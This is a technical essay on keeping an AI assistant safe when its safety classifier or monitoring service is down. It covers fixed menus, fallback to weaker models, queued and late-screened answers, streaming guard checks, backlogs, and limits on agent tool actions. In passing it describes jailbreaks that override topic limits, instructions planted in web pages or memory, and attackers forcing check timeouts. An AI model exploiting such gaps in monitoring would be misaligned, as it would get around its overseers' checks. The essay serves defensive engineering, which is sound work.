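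Which features to switch off depends on the threat. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. It protects against planted instructions meant to send a user's private data to a stranger, so it restricts features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, such as web browsing, which works only on stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may therefore be stale or missing. File uploads, memory and image generation stay on, because the aim is to stop data leaving. Lockdown Mode switches features off by fixed rule instead of trying to detect attacks, so an operator could use the same design when safety services are not returning verdicts.

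Switching off image generation prevents sexualised pictures of real people and forged evidence, but it also takes the feature away from teachers, designers and anyone else with an ordinary use for pictures. A narrower limit is to make every picture look drawn. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now produces cartoon-style images when a request depicts election interference. When the reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, ChatGPT produced an illustration, and it did so again after a follow-up request. ChatGPT has to recognise election requests to apply this style selectively. During an outage, an operator could apply it to all pictures without having to recognise any requests, but a drawing can still be abusive.

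Limiting the length of answers makes it harder to get long instructions or bulk text. A cap of 150 tokens allows roughly 110 English words, so a 1,200-word set of instructions would take about 11 requests. The cap slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and it works better with a limit on requests per user. Short answers also take a local guard model less time to check. The cap affects programmers and translators most. A hard cap can also be dangerous, because it may cut off an answer about a medicine just before the warning. The operator should also instruct the model to write briefly and put warnings first.

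Some assistants have a memory, where they save notes about a user to use in later conversations. If an attacker plants an instruction in a web page during an outage and the assistant saves it as a note, that note can affect conversations long after the safety service has recovered. Switching memory off removes this risk, but the assistant may then suggest a recipe with nuts to someone whose allergy it had on record. Making the memory read-only is usually better, because the existing notes were saved while the checks were working.

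An operator can also restrict the assistant, or its riskier functions, to verified accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme for security professionals whose legitimate work might trigger OpenAI's monitors. Users can verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. During an outage, this restriction would keep out attackers who open new accounts to replace blocked ones. It would not help against stolen accounts or instructions planted in a verified user's email. It would also shut out new customers, people without identity documents, and people who want to ask about abuse or illness anonymously.

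The operator has to keep the list of verified accounts on its own servers, in case the identity service is down as well. According to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), Meta uses AI to place suspected teenagers under its teen protections even if they claim to be adults. An operator with a similar system should save each result with the account, also on its own servers. If the age model fails, accounts with no saved result can get the teenage settings until it recovers.

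### Limiting topics without a topic classifier

Limiting an assistant to a list of permitted topics removes the risk from all other topics. A classifier normally decides whether a message fits the list, but that classifier may be part of the service that has failed. Instructing the model to discuss only shoes, for example, is a weak substitute because a jailbreak can override the instruction.

The safest alternative is a fixed menu. The shop's customer sees buttons for tracking an order, returning an item, finding opening hours and reaching a member of staff. Each button leads to prewritten text or to a form that accepts only input in the right format, such as an eight-digit order number. The customer can't type a free message and the model writes nothing, so there is no text to classify.

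Search over approved documents gives customers more freedom because they can type their own questions. The software ranks the shop's reviewed help pages by how well they match the question. A simple method scores each page by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. If the best score is high enough, the customer sees that page exactly as the staff wrote it. Otherwise, they see the menu. Because the reviewed pages are harmless, even a harmful question can't bring up a harmful answer. The illustrative pseudocode below includes a check for crisis messages.

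```
restricted_answer(message):
    if message matches CRISIS_WORDS:  return CRISIS_TEXT + MENU
    if message is a menu choice:      return FIXED_TEXT[message]
    page, score = search(message, APPROVED_PAGES)
    if score >= THRESHOLD:            return page.text
    return MENU                       # the model is never called
```

The search can pick the wrong page, such as the returns policy for furniture when the customer asked about shoes, so each page should state what it covers. Search systems that use a model to compare meanings instead of words find better matches, but they need that model to be available during the outage.

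An operator that wants the assistant's model to rewrite the approved page as a friendlier answer can send the model only that page and a standard instruction to summarise it. If the model also received the customer's message, customers could easily evade the topic limit. For example, "What is your returns policy? Also, write a threatening letter to my neighbour" would match the returns page, and the model would receive both requests.

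Suppose the menu and help pages cover 60% of the example assistant's legitimate requests, which is also an invented figure. They would then serve 107,460 people during the outage, and no harmful requests would reach the model. A shop would be better off with this than with failing closed, but a general assistant's menu would cover almost nothing that people ask.

Topic limits on open conversation are much harder to enforce by removing features. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that Meta plans AI characters for teenagers that keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. A character that chats freely about hobbies can't use a menu, so the system has to detect when the conversation moves to other topics. If that detection fails, the operator has little choice but to switch the characters off.

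### Switching to a less capable model

Anthropic and OpenAI already send some requests to weaker models in normal operation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic either blocks it or reruns it on a less capable model, depending on the subject.

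| Subject of the flagged request | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Development of the most advanced language models | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers using Claude's API have to turn this behaviour on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can let Anthropic choose the replacement or name up to three models for the API to try in order.

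OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and warned that the monitors might occasionally flag harmless work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an extra check while the user waits. It may also offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model without this check. Codex won't switch to Luna unless the user chooses it.

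The automatic switches act on a verdict, and in Anthropic's API only a verdict triggers the fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the developer gets the error. The UK AI Security Institute notes the same condition in the manual for Inspect, its model-testing software. An operator who wants to switch models when no verdict arrives has to write that rule.

Such a rule would send far more traffic to the weaker model. If a classifier flags 1% of the example assistant's requests, the weaker model handles one request a second, but it would have to handle all 100 if the safety service stopped responding. In Anthropic's system, the user gets the original refusal when the fallback model is overloaded, and Anthropic tells developers to plan capacity for the number of refusals they expect. An operator that planned for 1% would refuse almost all requests during such an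 outage.

Without a verdict, the operator would also have no harm category to help it choose a model. Anthropic's default routing uses the category, so a flagged biology request can go to Opus 5 while a hacking request goes to Opus 4.8. The operator would instead need one model that is acceptable for every subject, which probably means a weaker one than most requests need.

When a classifier stops a streamed answer, Anthropic's fallback model continues from the text already written. If the safety service fails partway through an answer, the operator should instead discard the unchecked part and have a weaker model answer from the beginning. If the weaker model continued the unchecked part, it could complete instructions that it couldn't have started.

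Anthropic's API also records which model took over a conversation and, for about an hour, sends later messages straight to that model. This avoids repeating a request that the classifiers would probably decline again. After an outage, the same rule would keep customers on the weaker model even though full checks had resumed, so the operator should clear the record once the safety service recovers.

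Switching to a weaker model when the safety check returns no verdict has one advantage over failing open. An attacker who forces the check to time out gets the weaker model instead of unchecked access to the strongest one.

### Less dangerous answers, less reliable refusals

A less capable model can do less harm when the harm requires skill. A model that can't write a working exploit can't give one to a criminal, even if it complies with the request. Anthropic's rules for biology follow this reasoning. Anthropic doesn't switch biology questions from Opus 5 to another model because it judges Opus 5 less capable than Claude Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. It added the switch for Opus 5.5 because that model is more capable in biology.

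The weaker model may also agree to harmful requests more often. If it is older, its developer may not have trained it against jailbreaks that appeared later, and a small model can fail to recognize the harmful intent behind a veiled request. Lower capability occasionally makes a model safer, since it can't follow instructions written in a cipher it can't decode.

The operator can weigh the two effects by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by the average damage per answer. Suppose the strong model answers 5% of harmful exploit requests and each answer does 10 units of damage, for an average of 0.5 per request. If the weak model answers 15% but each answer does only 2 units of damage, the average falls to 0.3. Any model can write a threatening letter, so the damage there stays at 10, and at the same answer rates the average rises to 1.5. Switching models therefore makes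 sense for an assistant whose worst risks are technical, but may make matters worse for one that attracts requests for harassment or talks with vulnerable people.

Only a test can show which effect is larger. The operator can send both models the same harmful requests, including some jailbreaks, and have someone judge how much each answer would help. The test needs to be fairly large. Even if the weaker model refuses all of 300 requests, its true rate of answering could still be as high as 1%. The operator should also test both models on ordinary questions, because a weaker model gives more wrong answers to everyone.

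### Fixed responses and crisis information

Some information should be available in every mode, even if the assistant refuses everything else. This includes contact details for emergency services, suicide and domestic violence helplines, and poison control centres. The operator can write messages with these details in advance, have a specialist review them, and store them on its own servers, so that the software can display them without calling the model or the safety service.

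Failing closed can do serious harm. Suppose one legitimate request in a thousand during the outage comes from someone in crisis. The example assistant would show an error message to 179 such people, some of whom might not seek help elsewhere. Others, such as a patient using the assistant to translate for a nurse, have urgent needs that no fixed text can meet. An operator that fails closed should at least point people to another source of help.

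A keyword list that triggers crisis information can be much broader than one that blocks messages, but it will still miss people who describe their distress indirectly. If its recall were only 32%, like that of the short list Broadhurst and colleagues tested, 122 of the 179 people would see no crisis number. It is safer to put the information in every outage notice and keep a permanent link on the screen. The app can also store a copy in case the operator's servers fail too.

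Fixed messages should skip the output check, since staff have already reviewed them. Otherwise a blocklist containing "suicide" could block the assistant's own helpline message. Fixed messages also need maintenance, because helpline numbers change and a number for one country is useless in another. The operator should dial each number as part of its regular drills.

HeadTopics' *Prosecutors urge AI companies to add safeguards against gun violence* reports on letters that a group of US prosecutors sent to several companies after reports linked chatbots to a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas. The prosecutors want a chatbot to enter a crisis protocol when someone shows interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user rephrases or claims to be role-playing. An operator could keep the protocol in place by marking the conversation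 in its own records, outside the text that the model reads. The mark would still work during an outage if the degraded mode can read it. Some novelists and hunters would be marked by mistake, so a human reviewer should be able to remove the mark.

Fixed messages can also address people who might harm others. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. An operator could show a similar message when its blocklist stops a request, telling the person where to get treatment.

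### Features withdrawn for repair

Companies have withdrawn features while they repaired the safeguards around them. None of the cases below involved an outage of a safety service, but they show which features companies chose to withdraw and how long repairs can take.

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app. Raghavan (2024) explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Users could still generate images of animals and other subjects, according to Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash*. Google brought the feature back about six months later, starting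 with paying users in English. By then, according to Google's *New in Gemini*, it had improved its test sets and had testers try to break the feature. A limit like Google's requires software that detects requests for images of people, so during an outage it would be simpler to switch off all image generation.

In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it decided to suspend the characters for all teenagers until a new version was ready. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that the suspension also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software classifies as teenagers. Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant, which Meta said already had age-appropriate protections.

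xAI has restricted its chatbot Grok in opposite ways. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X in July 2025, xAI switched off its text replies and left image generation on, according to Information Age's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade*. Six months later the images were the problem. Grok had generated undressed images of women and children, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January xAI was limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. A subscription gives the company a payment record but doesn't check what anyone asks for. The separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without one.

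## Holding requests until they can be checked

An operator can also delay the full check until the safety service recovers. In the meantime, the software can queue the prompt before the model runs, let the model answer but withhold the text, or show the answer at once and screen it later. The choice determines whether users wait and what an attacker can gain from a long outage.

### Queued prompts, withheld answers and late screening

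To queue a prompt, the software saves the message with its conversation and time of arrival, and tells the user that the answer will come later. When the circuit breaker closes, the software sends the queued prompts to the safety service and passes the approved ones to the model. The answers then go through the usual output check. No unscreened prompt reaches the model, even in a day-long outage, but meanwhile users get only a notice and the queue keeps growing.

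To withhold an answer, the software sends the prompt to the model immediately and stores the finished answer until the safety service has checked both the prompt and the answer. The user sees the same notice but gets the answer sooner after recovery, because the model has already written it. The operator pays for every answer, including those that the service later blocks and those that nobody comes back to read. At 160 tokens each, 30 minutes of the example assistant's answers come to 28.8 million tokens. The model also works on unscreened prompts, so this design is safe only if the model can do nothing except write text. If it could issue refunds, for example, withholding the answer wouldn't stop a refund it had already issued.

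With late screening, the software shows the answer at once and saves a copy of the exchange to check afterwards. The user notices nothing unless the software later removes the answer. The system still fails open, although it keeps a record, so about 30 harmful requests a minute reach the example assistant's model until the safety service returns.

### Why streaming makes withholding harder

A model that writes 40 tokens a second needs 25 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. With streaming, the user starts reading almost immediately. If the software withholds the whole answer until it is checked, the user looks at an empty screen for 25 seconds, even when the safety service is working normally. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) describes the choice this creates for any check that needs the complete answer. Either some users read harmful text before the software withdraws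 it, or every user waits.

Many products compromise by checking the answer in chunks. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, argues that the software must decide on each chunk before releasing it, because it cannot take back text the user has already received. The illustrative pseudocode below follows that order and adds a rule for missing verdicts.

```
show_answer(stream):
    shown = ""
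    for chunk in stream:
        verdict = check(shown + chunk, deadline = 2 seconds)
        if verdict is ALLOW:  display chunk; shown = shown + chunk
        if verdict is BLOCK:  stop; display refusal; return
        if no verdict:        hold chunk; start degraded mode; return
```

Keyword lists can produce false matches where chunks meet. If a list contains the whole word "color" and a chunk ends there, the entry matches, but the next chunk may begin with "s", making the word "colors", which shouldn't match. Frost's software treats a match at the end of the text as provisional until the next character arrives. It also stores how much of each pattern has matched so far, so it doesn't have to rescan the whole answer with every chunk. For an answer of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, storing this progress cut the checking time from 97 to 30 milliseconds. With 512-character chunks,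 rescanning was faster.

The main vendors support checking content either before or after displaying it, but their defaults differ. The table draws on Microsoft's *Content streaming*, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

| Product | Default | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Holds each chunk until the filter clears it | Asynchronous Filter shows text at once and signals a violation within about 1,000 characters |
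| Amazon Bedrock | Holds chunks until the guardrail has scanned them | Asynchronous mode shows chunks at once and blocks later ones after it finds a violation |
| NVIDIA's guardrail library | Shows each 200-token chunk, then checks it | `stream_first: False` checks each chunk before showing it |

NVIDIA's default setting shows the user about 150 words before checking them. With its stricter setting, the first chunk takes 5 seconds to fill at 40 tokens a second, and the check adds to that. Smaller chunks shorten the wait but need more checks. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Bedrock's agents check every 50 characters by default. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because the user would already have read it.

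Microsoft recommends its default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal developer tools or creative writing, if the application can remove text it has already displayed. Customers had to apply for approval when Microsoft (2023) introduced the filter, but now any customer can select it. AI SDK's help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on the advice to switch to it when Azure's text arrives slowly and in large chunks. Some applications may therefore use it only for speed, without code to remove displayed text.

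If the safety service fails, an application that holds chunks until they are checked stops mid-sentence and has to explain why to the user. An application that shows text first keeps going, and the 1,000-character limit has no effect because no signal arrives. That application can enforce the limit itself by pausing the display when the text runs more than 1,000 characters past the last `check_offset`.

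### Checking unfinished answers

A local guard model that replaces the failed service may judge half-written answers badly. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole, and 36.8% when it checked them word by word as they were generated. Another model of the same size, which they trained for streaming, wrongly flagged 2.3% and caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of the text. These results come from their own dataset. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes errors on partial answers to the missing later text, without which a guard refuses sensitive but harmless answers and misses some jailbreaks.

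Waiting for the end of each sentence gives the guard more text to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that checks one sentence while the main model writes the next, and the user sees only checked sentences. Across five tests, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 74% and 23% on the same tests. Much of the gap in false alarms comes from the test that Yu and colleagues built. On the other four, their guard averaged 8% and Llama Guard 14%.

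Running the checks while the model keeps writing also hides most of the delay. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer, while the overlapping design added 36 at normal writing speeds. If the guard is slower than the model, however, the user sees text at roughly the guard's speed, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026).

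### How a backlog grows and clears

When a service stops for 30 minutes and 100 requests arrive each second, the queue reaches 180,000. Suppose that the recovered service can check 130 requests a second. New requests take up 100 of those, so only 30 a second are left for the backlog, and clearing it takes 180,000 ÷ 30 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. The drain time depends on the spare capacity:

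drain time = backlog / (checking capacity − arrival rate)

| Checking capacity | Spare capacity | Time to clear 180,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 110 a second | 10 a second | 300 minutes |
| 130 a second | 30 a second | 100 minutes |
| 200 a second | 100 a second | 30 minutes |
| 400 a second | 300 a second | 10 minutes |

The third row agrees with the rule in David Yanacek's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* (Amazon Builders' Library) that after an hour's outage, a system needs double its usual capacity for another hour to catch up. Few operators pay for that much spare checking capacity, and a hosted service may cap how many requests each customer can send. If the operator queued prompts instead of withholding answers, the assistant's model needs the same spare capacity because it has to answer the backlog as well. The operator should release the backlog in steps, as it does with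 returning live traffic.

Yanacek describes a queue as having two modes. In the fast mode, it is nearly empty and adds almost no delay. An outage or surge quickly puts it into a backlog mode, where delays grow and recovery can take hours. In his example, a 30-minute surge leaves ten times as many messages as the system can process in 30 minutes, so it needs 300 minutes to catch up. By then many of the results are useless, so the queue has caused the unavailability it was meant to prevent.

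Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait. The average number of items in a system, *L*, equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the average time each item spends there, *W*:

*L* = λ × *W*

By Little's law, a service that receives 100 messages a second has an average of 10 in progress if each takes a tenth of a second, and 1,000 if each takes 10 seconds. The same law applies to the checks. Checking 16 sentences in each of 100 answers a second means 1,600 checks a second, and at 36 milliseconds each, about 58 run at once on average.

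For the example assistant, the queue grows from zero to 180,000 and shrinks back to zero over 130 minutes, with an average length of 90,000. Dividing by 100 arrivals a second gives an average wait of 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. Of the 780,000 requests that arrive in those 130 minutes, 600,000 arrive after the service has recovered. If the software checks the oldest requests first, those users wait too, and someone who writes just as the service recovers waits 23 minutes.

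### Expiry, newest-first processing and priorities

If the software checks the newest requests first, those 600,000 users get an answer almost immediately, and it uses its spare capacity to work backwards through the backlog. The total waiting time stays the same but falls entirely on the 180,000 people who wrote during the outage. They wait 65 minutes on average, and the person who wrote first waits 130 minutes.

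An expiry time removes a request from the queue once it is too old to be useful. If requests expire after two minutes, the queue never holds more than 12,000, and the recovered service clears it in 400 seconds. The software tells the other 168,000 users that it couldn't help. The table covers all 780,000 requests and assumes that people give up after two minutes, an invented figure.

| Rule | Checked within two minutes | Longest wait |
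|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, no expiry | 52,000 | 30 minutes |
| Newest first, no expiry | about 603,000 | 130 minutes |
| Oldest first, expiry after two minutes | 612,000 | 2 minutes |

Even with the expiry time, only 12,000 of the 180,000 requests from the outage, about 7%, get an answer. For a live assistant in a 30-minute outage, queuing is therefore little better than failing closed. Queuing works much better in short outages. If the service is down for 90 seconds, the backlog is 9,000 requests, nobody waits more than 90 seconds, and the queue clears in five minutes.

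Software that processes the newest requests first still has to check messages from the same conversation in order, because a later message may make no sense without the earlier ones. An operator can get an effect similar to newest-first processing by moving old requests to a separate queue and working on that queue only when the main one is empty. Yanacek describes Amazon systems that do this.

Giving a small group of requests priority shortens their wait and delays the rest only slightly. Suppose 10% of the example assistant's requests have priority. With 18,000 of them in the backlog and 10 new ones arriving each second, the service can clear the priority backlog in 150 seconds, although the whole queue still takes 100 minutes. Priority should depend on the type of task or account, not on the wording of the request, because users would soon learn to call ordinary requests urgent. Limits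 per customer matter too, because one customer's automated traffic can fill the queue for everyone else. An attacker who added 30 requests a second to the example assistant's traffic would stop its queue from shrinking.

### Repeated submissions

Impatient users have the same effect as that attacker. When an answer doesn't come, they resend the message or open a new conversation, and the duplicate requests add to the overload just as automatic retries do.

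If 20 extra copies arrive each second until the queue is empty, the backlog after 30 minutes is 216,000 and the spare capacity falls from 30 checks a second to 10. Clearing the queue then takes 6 hours instead of 100 minutes. If 30 extra copies arrive each second, the queue never clears.

The software can prevent most duplicate requests by numbering each message and replacing the waiting copy when the same user sends the same text again. An honest notice also helps, because a user who sees "Your question is saved, and we'll email you the answer" has less reason to resend it than one who sees a spinning wheel. The software should offer a cancel button and drop the requests of users who have closed the page, unless they asked for an email. If the queue still grows beyond what the service can clear in time, the software should reject new requests immediately.

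The queue can also create duplicates. Amazon's queue service hands a message to a second worker if the first hasn't finished within a set time, in case the first has crashed. If the checks are just slow, several workers end up checking the same message, which makes the overload worse. A worker can prevent this by regularly signalling to the queue that it's still busy. If every attempt to check a message fails, for example because it's too long for the classifier, the message should go to a separate queue for staff to examine.

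### Work that can wait

AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* recommends queues for work that a system can process later, and warns against backlogs of requests that clients have already given up on. Batch jobs are well suited to queues. If a shop has its assistant write 20,000 product descriptions overnight and the safety service is down from 1:00 to 1:30, spare capacity of 30 requests a second clears them in about 11 minutes, long before anyone arrives at work. Weekly reports and document summaries can also wait, because nobody is waiting at a screen for them.

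Scheduled agents can usually wait as well, but their instructions go out of date. An agent that planned at midnight to reorder 200 pairs of shoes may find in the morning that a colleague has already ordered them. After an outage, the software should restart such a task with fresh data instead of approving the old plan. Each queued job should also have a deadline, after which the software cancels it and tells the owner.

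Queuing works badly for live chat, since a shopper who wants to know whether a shop is open won't come back in an hour. Anyone in danger needs the fixed crisis information immediately. Some other requests can wait. Amazon generally prefers to accept orders on its retail site during a backlog, because an order is still worth having an hour later. A shop's assistant could do the same with returns by taking the order number on a form, confirming receipt, and processing the request after the service recovers.

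### Human reviewers

People can check requests while the service is down, but far too slowly for general traffic. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per item, checking the example assistant's 100 prompts per second would take 3,000 reviewers working without a break (100 × 30, by Little's law), and checking its answers as well would take more.

Review becomes possible when software first selects a small share of the requests. Llama Guard 3 1B, at its 1% setting, would flag about 2,300 of the 180,000 requests, or 1.3 a second. Keeping up with those would take 39 reviewers. Five reviewers would need almost four hours and would finish long after the outage ended. In practice, an operator would need more than 39, because a team with no spare capacity falls behind whenever several hard cases arrive together. Few operators could call in even 39 people within a few minutes.

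Human review suits a small number of important items, such as a report that a company is about to publish or a message to thousands of customers. A person can weigh context that a classifier misses, but tired reviewers working fast also make mistakes, and they may not know the language of the message. To approve an agent's action, a reviewer also has to understand what the action will change. The operator needs to write rules and train reviewers in advance, and give them a way to hand off distressing material.

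### The privacy cost of storing unchecked prompts

Queuing requests creates a store of private text that may not exist in normal operation. Microsoft, for example, states that it doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering. An operator that queues 30 minutes of the example assistant's traffic holds 180,000 conversations, some of them about illness, debt or a partner's violence. If the failed check normally removes personal data, the queue contains that data in full. An operator that withholds answers or screens them late must also store the model's replies.

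The operator can limit the harm by encrypting the queue, keeping it in the same region as the rest of the user's data, and deleting each item as soon as it has a verdict or expires. Backups and debug logs should exclude the queue, or they will keep the deleted text. The notice should tell users that the assistant is saving their message and let them delete it. Human review further reduces privacy because a stranger reads the conversation. A user who agreed to an automated check may not expect that, so the operator should ask first or remove names and contact details before a reviewer sees the text.

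Some operators promise customers that they keep no prompts. They can't queue prompts or screen them late without breaking that promise, unless each user's device stores the prompt and resends it once the safety service recovers. This is practical for queued prompts but unreliable for late screening, because an attacker would delete the record.

### What late screening can still do

By the time a late verdict arrives, the user has probably read the answer and may have copied it. Removing the answer is still useful because it stops the model from rereading it in later turns and disables any link the user has shared to the conversation.

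Warning the user matters most when the user is the person at risk. If the assistant told a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, an email correcting it an hour later could still prevent harm. Similarly, the owner of a leaked access key can replace it once warned. A warning does little when the user asked for instructions on hurting another person. The software can also delete generated images that it still stores, or cancel a refund that the payment system hasn't yet sent.

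Suspending an account prevents further misuse but requires better evidence than removing one answer does. More than two thirds of the example service's "unsafe" verdicts are wrong, so if each flagged request came from a different account, automatic suspension would lock out more than two innocent users for every guilty one. An operator can remove flagged answers automatically and suspend only accounts that a person has reviewed or that have several flagged requests.

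Nobody is waiting for these verdicts, so the software can check the riskiest exchanges first. If a small guard model scored every exchange during the outage, the restored service could check the 2,300 most suspicious in under 80 seconds of spare capacity. By the estimates for Llama Guard 3 1B, those would include 536 of the 900 harmful requests. The other 364 would be in the rest of the backlog, and the last of them might not be checked for 100 minutes.

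Operators can also lose legal protection by screening output late. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to protect customers against some copyright claims over the model's output. If the operator uses the Asynchronous Filter, this commitment might not cover text that Microsoft flags as protected material only after showing it.

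## Turning off tools and agent actions

A safety check that finishes late can still remove an answer from the screen, but it can't recall an email or bring back a deleted database. An assistant that uses tools therefore needs stricter rules for missing safety verdicts than one that only writes text. The simplest rule is to turn off the tools while the safety service is down and let the assistant keep answering questions.

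An unchecked answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a tool call takes effect as soon as it runs, often before anyone knows about it. It can also harm people who never used the assistant, such as colleagues who share a server. An agent's later steps often depend on its earlier ones, so if it picks the wrong folder in its third step, the next twenty may build on that mistake.

Turning off every tool leaves many legitimate requests unanswered, though. Suppose 25% of the example assistant's legitimate requests need it to look something up, and another 5% need it to change something, such as issuing a refund (both figures are invented). With every tool off, the assistant can answer 125,370 of the 179,100 legitimate requests in the 30-minute outage. If it keeps only the lookups, which change nothing, it can answer 170,145.

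### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

The operator has to sort its tools before an outage, because the service that normally checks each call will be unavailable during one. The most important properties are whether someone can undo the action and how many people it affects. The last column of the table is a recommendation.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who it can affect | Rule when no verdict arrives |
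|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files or records | Nothing has changed, but the text stays in the conversation | Usually only the user | Allow within the task's own folder or the customer's own account |
| Editing local files | Yes, if an earlier version exists | Usually only the user | Allow, except for files that other programs run automatically |
| Network calls | Not once data has left | Whoever receives the data, and anyone it describes | Allow only listed destinations |
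| Deletions | Only from a backup | Everyone who needs the data | Block, or move the item to a holding folder |
| Deployments to a live system, and payments | Sometimes, after the damage | Every user or customer of the system | Block |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a single scale of harm from 0 to 10 that combines whether an action is reversible with whether it stays in the user's workspace. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is reversible and stays there. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

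A tool's name is a poor guide to its risk. A tool that only reads can expose the agent to instructions planted in a web page, or to a password in a file that a later network call sends out. Fetching a page can also leak data, because the agent can write the data into the web address. Local edits are risky if they change a file such as `.bashrc`, whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal. Claude Code keeps a list of such protected files and treats changes to them differently from ordinary edits.

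The same command can also be routine or disastrous depending on its target. A `git push` sends code to a shared repository, which is normal if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the folder named by the variable `DIR`, but if `DIR` is blank, it starts deleting from the root of the disk. Rules therefore have to account for an action's target as well as its type.

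Rules that match the text of a command miss variants. Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing. A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system restricts what a program can write to or connect to, however the agent words the command. It also doesn't need a model to judge the command.

### Claude Code's decision order

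Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions this way. According to Anthropic, each action goes through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. If the action matches one of the user's own rules, that rule settles it. A rule can allow a command, forbid it, or require a question to the user.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits in the working directory, which is the project folder. Writes to protected files are an exception, and so is the first read outside the folder, which leads to a question.
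3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent's model receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

Only the third step needs a working classifier. During an outage the agent can still read code, edit project files and run commands that the user allowed in advance, such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. It can't take any action that would have gone to the classifier.

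An operator can change which of these steps depend on the classifier, but each choice has a drawback. A narrow rule that allows one script can let a destructive option through, because the classifier never checks the command. Claude Code has a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the user's allow rules. This gets such commands checked when the classifier is available, but leaves the agent with almost no shell commands during an outage.

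The classifier also enforces limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which also keeps working if the classifier fails.

A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds some. An operator who copies this design also needs a rule for what happens when that check fails. Otherwise the agent will keep reading web pages that haven't been scanned.

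### When Claude Code gets no verdict

The kind of failure determines what happens to the action as well as whether a retry helps, as Anthropic documents.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The request to the classifier fails, for example because of overload or a timeout | Denies the action and names the cause if it can |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Denies the action; another attempt usually works |
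| A separate filter refuses the request because of earlier text in the conversation | Denies the action and tells the model to move on to other tasks |
| The conversation is too long to check, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, or skips the action if nobody is there |
| The server doesn't review the session at all | Sends the actions to a classifier of its own |
| The server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action | Denies the action, and ends the turn after ten such responses in a row |
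| The classifier isn't available to review a subagent's finished work | Delivers the report with a note to verify the work first |

Normally the server reviews actions as part of the session's ordinary requests to the model. Some connections don't support this, for example because a company's gateway strips the review results out of the replies. On those connections, Claude Code sends separate requests to a substitute classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If the server's review merely fails or times out on one action, Claude Code denies the action and does not use the substitute.

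On a direct connection, the server review and the substitute both run on Anthropic's servers, so they probably share dependencies. A large outage there would probably also stop the agent's own model, leaving the agent unable to propose actions. Partial failures are more dangerous because the model can keep proposing actions without any review.

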